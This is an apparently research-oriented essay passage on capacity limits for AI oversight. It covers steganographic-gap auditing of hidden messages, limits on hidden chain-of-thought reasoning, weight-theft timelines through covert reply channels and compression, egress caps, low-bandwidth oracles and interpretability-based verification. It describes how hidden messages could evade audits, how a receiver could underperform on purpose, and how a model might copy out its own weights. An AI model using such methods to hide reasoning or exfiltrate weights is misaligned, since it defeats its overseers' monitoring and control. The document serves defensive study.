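*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to look for hidden messages without knowing what honest text looks like. It compares a receiver, who may be able to decode a hidden message, with a sentinel, a trusted reader of similar ability who does not know the code. Both attempt the same task with and without the suspect text. The auditor can score them by accuracy or any other measure of success instead of prediction loss.

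The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain from seeing the text minus the sentinel's gain. Suppose both answer 50 percent of a set of questions correctly without the text. With it, the receiver answers 90 percent correctly and the sentinel 60 percent. The receiver gained 40 points and the sentinel 10, so the gap is 30 points, or three-quarters of the receiver's gain. If the receiver were simply the better reader, improving from 70 to 90 percent while the sentinel improved from 50 to 70, the gap would be zero.

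The gap depends on how useful the hidden information is, not on its length. One bit that settles a yes/no question can raise the receiver's accuracy from 50 to 100 percent, while a thousand-bit watermark that identifies the company behind a model may not help with the task. The gap can be large even when the hidden message is statistically undetectable, because the auditor looks at the message's effect on the receiver's decisions as well as the text.

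The older theory of detection is a special case. Suppose the task is to tell texts with hidden messages from ordinary ones, both kinds are equally common, and the receiver can always tell them apart. Seeing the text then raises the receiver's accuracy from 50 to 100 percent. If the total variation distance between the two kinds of text is 0.1, seeing the text raises a sentinel's accuracy only from 50 to 55 percent, even with unlimited computing power. The sentinel gains 45 points less than the receiver. This gap is 90 percent of the receiver's 50-point gain, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance.

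Anwar and colleagues also prove that a gap of zero does not rule out a hidden message. If the message is irrelevant to the auditor's task, as a watermark usually is, decoding it does not help the receiver with that task, so the gap is zero.

A message can also be useless until the receiver learns something else. Suppose the auditor's task is to predict a coin toss, and the encrypted message records whether that toss matches a second one. The receiver can decode the message but does not know the second toss, so it is right half the time. Once it learns the second toss, it is always right, while the sentinel stays at 50 percent. The gap between them grows from zero to 50 percentage points, although the message has not changed. For an AI system, the missing information could be a sign that testing has ended.

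Their third result is that, for any finite set of audit tasks, some hidden message has a gap of zero on all of them and a positive gap on another task. The sender can encrypt a fresh random bit unrelated to the auditor's questions, which gives the receiver an advantage only when someone asks about that bit. To evade the audit this way, the sender must choose a message that is useless for every task on the auditor's list. Testing for the most serious harms therefore rules out messages that would immediately help cause them, but not messages that become useful later.

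A positive gap can be misleading too, because it is defined by the best each reader could do, while an experiment measures only what each one did. In one test with a planted code, the receiver judged every loan application correctly and the sentinel judged 48 percent correctly, an apparent gap of 52 points. When the sentinel was asked to rewrite each text in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65 percent and the gap fell to 35 points. A receiver could also perform badly on purpose to hide its advantage. The method requires that auditors can give both readers the same text and that any benefit appears before the test ends.

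### Passing bits and computing with them

Hiding its reasoning is harder for a model than hiding a message, which only requires encoding information the model already has. To hide reasoning, the model must write down intermediate results in disguise and then read them back to calculate the next ones.

A language model runs all its layers once for every token it writes. Each layer uses the results of the layer below, so the number of layers limits how many steps the model can take in sequence in one pass. A longer prompt gives the model more to process in parallel but does not add layers. The model can take more steps in sequence only by writing a token and reading it back, which is one reason models write out a chain of thought before they answer.

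*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what a model can do without its chain of thought. The paper treats a single pass as a shallow circuit, a network of logic gates whose depth stays the same however long the input is. The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit of a given depth and size can reach on it. If someone replaces the chain of thought with text that does not depend on its content, such as filler words, no transformer can exceed the ceiling, regardless of its training.

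One example is the task of combining a long series of rearrangements of five objects, each made up of an even number of swaps. The final order is one of 60 possibilities. Under a standard conjecture about circuits, no shallow circuit can find it noticeably more often than chance once the series is long enough, but a model that already has the answer can transmit it in six bits.

A model can work out the answer by writing down the current order after each rearrangement, which takes about 5.9 bits per rearrangement. If a 500-token reply can carry at most 500 hidden bits, the model can hide at most 84 of these intermediate results in it. It could still follow more than 84 rearrangements, because it can combine several in one pass. Even so, a limit on hidden bits restricts this kind of reasoning much more than it restricts passing the final answer.

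The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow, so it does not determine how many steps a particular model can perform in one pass. In experiments by He and colleagues, erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems. The theorem also does not require the chain to be readable, so a model could in principle do the necessary reasoning in a private code while the overseer saw only ordinary text. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found that models learned to pass hidden values more easily than to reason through them, although the models did learn to reason this way on one task where hiding information was especially convenient.

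In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose measuring how much unseen reasoning a model could do by its opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation it can perform without interpretable intermediate steps. They calculated upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and released a program that does the same for other networks. Their results suggest that mixture-of-experts models have less opaque depth than ordinary ones.

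Such a limit on depth constrains hidden reasoning only while the chain of thought remains interpretable. If a model learned to reason in disguised text, those steps would also be hidden, and the longest hidden computation could grow with the length of the text. A depth limit also does little to prevent a model from recognizing an "act now" signal and starting a plan already stored in its weights, since that may take only a few steps. It does more to hinder a model that has to work out a long plan itself.

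## Where capacity limits give usable guarantees

A cap on hidden bits does little to stop a short signal such as "act now", but it can stop a long message that can't be compressed. The weights of a large model nearly fit that description, and Anthropic already limits outgoing data to make them harder to steal.

### Stealing weights through replies

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters in bfloat16 take up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or 2 terabytes. Suppose a thief controls the servers that run the model, but can get data out only by hiding it in replies to customers. If the service produces 10^11 tokens a day and each token carries one hidden bit, sending the weights takes 160 days. If a monitor can limit the thief to 0.01 bits per token, sending them takes 16,000 days, or about 44 years.

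The thief can shorten this by compressing the weights. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, point out that ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs efficiently, while a thief can repair a damaged model afterwards. Their method splits the weights into small groups, replaces each group with the nearest entry in a codebook of typical groups, and does the same to the remaining error. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights from the codebook and trains them further.

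One test of this used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After being compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter and trained on a further billion tokens, it scored only 1.6 percent lower than the original on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. A model with random weights scored no better than chance after the same further training, so the compressed model's ability came from the stolen bits. The evidence for larger models is weaker. A model with 7 billion parameters, compressed to 1.52 bits each and retrained on much less text, scored 48.5 percent on an exam where guessing gives 25 percent.

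Brown and colleagues describe their main result as 16-fold compression and suggest that up to 100-fold may be possible. The higher figure rests partly on a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights they could approximate closely with 0.1 bits each, which does not establish that the restored model would work well. Applied to the trillion-parameter example, the two factors give these times:

| What the thief sends | At 1 hidden bit per token | At 0.01 hidden bits per token |
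|---|---|---|
| Full file (1.6 × 10^13 bits) | 160 days | 44 years |
| Compressed 16 times (10^12 bits) | 10 days | 2.7 years |
| Compressed 100 times (1.6 × 10^11 bits) | 1.6 days | 160 days |

Each extra day a theft takes is another chance to catch the thief. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability of detection per day. If that probability is 1 percent, a theft that takes ten days succeeds 90 percent of the time, and one that takes 160 days succeeds 20 percent of the time.

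A firm guarantee would need a proof that nobody can compress the weights beyond some factor. The facts a model stores provide part of that proof. If a model can recall 2 bits of random facts per parameter, the density that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, then compressing it below 2 bits per parameter must destroy some of those facts. A thief who wants all of them can therefore compress 16-bit weights at most eightfold. But a thief may care more about the model's programming skill than about obscure birth dates, and can relearn published facts from public text.

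The table also assumes that the thief can read every reply. A thief using fake accounts that receive a thousandth of the traffic needs a thousand times as long. Pictures can carry more hidden data than text, though. If each picture has room for 3 million hidden bits and the service sends out a million pictures a day, the full file gets out in a little over five days.

### Capping everything that leaves

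A defender who limits the total data leaving the data centre does not need to estimate how much each token or picture might hide. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) write in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave, an adversary cannot steal more than 10 gigabytes of anything, whatever the method. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) argued for such a limit because it is relatively simple to enforce. Even a cap too loose to rule out theft forces the thief to take over a large share of the outgoing traffic.

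But a cap on output has to be large enough to carry customers' replies. At 17 bits per uncompressed token, 10^11 tokens a day come to about 210 gigabytes. If the file used the whole of a cap that size, leaving no room for replies, all 2 terabytes would get out in nine and a half days, or in 14 hours if compressed 16 times.

Compressing the replies makes a tighter cap possible. Rinberg and colleagues compressed chat text to about a tenth of its original size, using a small language model with a separate adapter for each of ten topics. If a whole service could do the same, a cap of 21 gigabytes a day would be enough for its customers, and stealing the full file would take at least 94 days. Asking the model for a succinct rewrite before compression lowered the fraction to 3–4% on competition mathematics, but customers would then receive the rewrite instead of the model's original text.

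The cap does not stop a thief from taking small amounts of data. At 0.01 hidden bits per token, extracting the full weights takes 44 years, but extracting an 80-megabyte adapter takes about 15 hours and a 256-bit key takes a fraction of a second. The cap also does not stop a person from carrying out a storage drive, or a competitor from training a new model on ordinary replies.

### Limits at AI companies

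Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold model weights. Anthropic described these controls as more experimental than the other measures in the same programme. It expected that rates would eventually be low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise deeply compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed. One early benefit was that engineers had to find out how data was leaving the company's internal systems.

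Anthropic does not give the rate in its descriptions of the control, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above with real figures. Its claims are also modest, and in its February 2026 risk report it wrote that the limits make stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. Its security programme aims to stop most non-state attackers, and treats nation-states and sophisticated insiders as out of scope. In a later risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered whether the model might copy its own weights out of the company, and rated the combined assurance from weight security, other blocking measures and after-the-fact monitoring as weak.

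*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, 2026), a draft from May 2026, includes a stricter design. It sets requirements for the highest of five security levels, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. One control, *Prevent Exfiltration*, requires hardware that physically limits the outgoing data rate, so the limit holds even if attackers take over all the software without being detected. The operator sets the rate based on the model's size and how long theft must remain infeasible.

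The control's main stated assumption is that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If it is not, the operator needs a different defence. To keep the outputs small, the standard suggests removing a model's reasoning text from its replies before they leave the protected area, and moving systems that need a lot of data inside it.

Complete isolation would be stricter still. In its May 2026 *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments soon. Work on verifying inference, such as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, is complementary. It checks that each reply is what the model should have produced, with the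 aim of reducing how much a thief can hide in it.

### The Orange Book

Computer security had numerical limits on hidden channels long before language models. The US Department of Defense published them in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book. The standard covered computers that held secrets at several levels of classification, where a program with access to top-secret files could leak their contents to a program without clearance through covert channels like those Lampson described.

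The Orange Book classified a covert channel as "high" bandwidth if it could carry more than 100 bits per second. Many computer terminals then ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak secrets that fast. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings, because they were deeply built into the design of shared computers and removing them would have slowed the machine for everyone. The standard also called for administrators to be able, wherever possible, to audit the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds.

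These thresholds were a compromise between secrecy and performance, and they protect large secrets much better than small ones. A channel of 1 bit per second leaks just under 4 megabytes a year, so stealing the trillion-parameter model would take about 500,000 years. But the same channel leaks a 56-bit key for DES, the US encryption standard in 1985, in less than a minute. Even at the auditing threshold of one bit in ten seconds, leaking the key takes only nine minutes and 20 seconds. An attacker who has already copied an encrypted archive can then read all of it, however large it is. Moskowitz and Kang proposed their small message criterion to address this kind of gap.

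To earn the higher ratings for a system, developers had to search for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum bandwidth of each. The thresholds could not be enforced on channels that nobody found. They also applied to each channel separately, so ten channels of 0.9 bits per second could together leak nine bits per second.

A large AI service that produces 10^11 tokens a day could carry about 11,600 hidden bits per second, even at 0.01 hidden bits per token. This is more than a hundred times the rate the Orange Book called high. A channel this fast is tolerable for protecting model weights only because the weights are so large.

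### Systems that choose from a list

A much tighter limit is possible if the system does not write text. In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) worry that an intelligent oracle, an AI system whose only action is to answer questions, could use its answers to manipulate its readers. Their low-bandwidth oracle has to pick each answer from a short list. A list of n answers limits it to at most log2 n bits per question, which is 1 bit for yes or no, 3.3 bits for ten answers and about 10 bits for a thousand.

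This limit holds however intelligent the oracle is, and ordinary software can enforce it by discarding any output that is not on the list. A short list also lets people consider the consequences of every answer before they ask the question. Suppose a charity asks which of ten projects to fund. The oracle can still recommend the worst of the ten, but it can't do more damage than that with a single answer, so the charity is safe if it would find any of the ten acceptable.

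The software has to close other channels too. If the oracle can decline to answer, declining counts as one more entry on the list. If it can choose among 1,024 distinguishable reply times, it gains another 10 bits, which the operator can remove by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

Over m questions with n possible answers each, an oracle can pass on a total of m × log2 n bits, so one with a thousand possible answers per question can pass on a 256-bit key in 26 questions. Checking every possible sequence of answers in advance also soon becomes impossible, because ten questions with ten answers each have 10 billion sequences. Armstrong and O'Rorke's design therefore rewards the oracle only for its performance on the current question, so that it has no reason to give a worse answer now as part of a longer plan. The capacity limit doesn't depend on this assumption about the oracle's motives,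 but a guarantee over many questions does, unless the operator also caps the number of questions.

However, the oracle can only return answers its users thought to list. Users can get around this limit when a question has a definite answer by asking enough narrow questions. For example, seventeen yes-or-no questions, each halving the remaining range, are enough to find the first five decimal places of a square root. Users have no such procedure for an open-ended request, such as designing a bridge.

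Rinberg and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much a few bits can improve a model's answers. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, tried to solve a problem and then wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered them, and Haiku revised its solution. Among problems that Haiku had first failed but at least one stronger model had solved, the revised solutions were correct for 23 to 72 percent on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

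Haiku achieved most of that gain without the ten bits from Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it recovered 19 percent of the school mathematics problems, compared with 23 percent when Opus answered. On programming tasks, the figures were 36 and 38 percent, and on competition mathematics Haiku did better alone. Opus also had the correct solutions, which a real oracle would not have. Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought small and inconsistent improvements.

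Better questions helped more on the programming tasks, where Haiku recovered 52 percent when Opus both wrote and answered the questions. But the questions then also carry information from Opus, so the total is no longer ten bits. Rinberg and colleagues suggest a layered system in which the most capable model gives only yes-or-no answers to a weaker model, which writes the text that users see. These results suggest that users would, for now, get little more than the weaker model's own ability.

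### Filling memory with random data

All these limits apply to data in transit. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, use a capacity limit on storage instead. They consider a small device, such as a wireless sensor, that may contain malicious code. The owner wants to be sure that the code is gone, but can only communicate with the device, and the malicious code may control its replies.

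The owner sends the device enough random data to fill its entire writable memory, then asks for the data back. Random data cannot be compressed, so the device has to overwrite everything else to keep it. If malicious code occupies k bits of memory, the device returns the right string with probability at most 2^−k, by the same counting argument as for a model too small to fit random labels. Code that occupies 20 bits goes undetected with a probability of less than one in a million. Once the device has passed, the owner can install clean software.

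Sending everything back is slow, so the device can instead return a short checksum. The checksum depends on a key that arrives at the end of the data, so the device can't compute it as the data arrives and discard the data. This version also relies on the checksum being cryptographically secure.

The guarantee holds only if the owner knows exactly how much memory the device has, the device is cut off from anything outside that could store the data for it, and a small piece of trusted read-only code runs the procedure. Under these conditions, the method excludes an 800-bit rule as reliably as a large archive, because it accounts for all of the device's memory. It does not prevent a new infection afterwards.

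Nobody appears to have published an equivalent for neural network weights, and building one would probably be difficult. The sensor does not have to do anything useful while its memory is full of random data, but a network has to keep working, so a defender could fill only its spare capacity. That spare capacity is not a separate, identifiable region of the network.

Training a network to memorize random strings would not fill the file either. At the measured 3.6 bits per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter model in bfloat16 could learn 360 billion random bits. That leaves 1.24 trillion bits of the file unaccounted for, so the proof would exclude only hidden content larger than this. The random strings would also take up capacity the model needs for useful knowledge.

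An operator who holds the file can still destroy any data hidden in the lowest few bits of the weights by overwriting those bits with fresh random ones or rounding them away. Neither method removes a rule built into the bits that the model needs.

Perito and Tsudik's method is better suited to the machine that runs a model than to the model itself. Suppose a server has 640 gigabytes of memory, the approved weights take up 100, and a normal workload needs 40 more. An inspector could fill the other 500 gigabytes with random data and check from time to time that it is still there. A second model of 300 gigabytes would then not fit, provided the server had no access to other storage. A second model of 30 gigabytes might fit in the memory set aside for the workload, and the server could free a little more space by compressing the approved weights, which are not perfectly random.

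### Accounting for all of a model's behaviour

A defender who cannot fill the spare capacity might try to explain everything the model does, so that any unexplained behaviour stands out. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (Hilton, 2024), from ARC, proposes scoring an explanation of a behaviour by its total surprise, which is the number of bits needed to state the explanation plus the number of bits of surprise that remain once it is given. A good explanation makes this total small.

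For example, suppose that a circuit with 20 binary inputs outputs yes for all 1,048,576 input combinations. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a fair coin landing heads, so the total is 1,048,576 bits. If an explanation predicts yes with 99 percent confidence for each input, about 15,200 bits of surprise remain. Now suppose someone notices that the last gate outputs yes whenever either a signal or its opposite is true, which is always the case. If it takes 30 bits to specify that gate and signal, the total falls to 30 bits because no surprise remains.

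The explanations ARC has in mind do not have to be proofs, because full proofs look too demanding for large networks. An explanation may treat two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. This makes the approach more practical but weakens the guarantee, since a carefully hidden backdoor could depend on a connection that the explanation missed.

Compact proofs keep the full guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of tiny transformers trained to find the largest of a few numbers. Running a model on every input always proves its accuracy, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. A shorter proof has to use an understanding of how the weights produce the answer. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, tried them on 151 trained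 models, and found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies one main obstacle to proving such bounds for larger models. A trained network never follows a neat algorithm exactly, and its weights contain many small deviations with no apparent pattern. A short proof cannot account for each deviation separately, so it has to assume the worst case for all of them, even though most would cancel out in practice. These worst cases accumulate with each step of the computation until the bound guarantees very little.

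In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, so the possible inputs are 14,400 pairs. The proofs ran three times faster than checking every input, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks.

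Even a 95 percent guarantee allows 720 wrong answers among the 14,400, and one is enough for a backdoor. The owner of a network this small can check every input. Progress towards fully explaining networks has been slow even for smaller ones. In 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks that it described as uninterpreted, each with fewer than 1,500 parameters.

Auditing a language model requires far greater precision. A model that predicts 10 trillion tokens with an average loss of 2.9 bits per token has a total loss of 29 trillion bits. Most of this comes from the ordinary unpredictability of text, which no explanation of the model can remove. To detect an 800-bit rule from the total alone, an auditor would have to know the ordinary part to within 800 bits, or about one part in 36 billion of the total.
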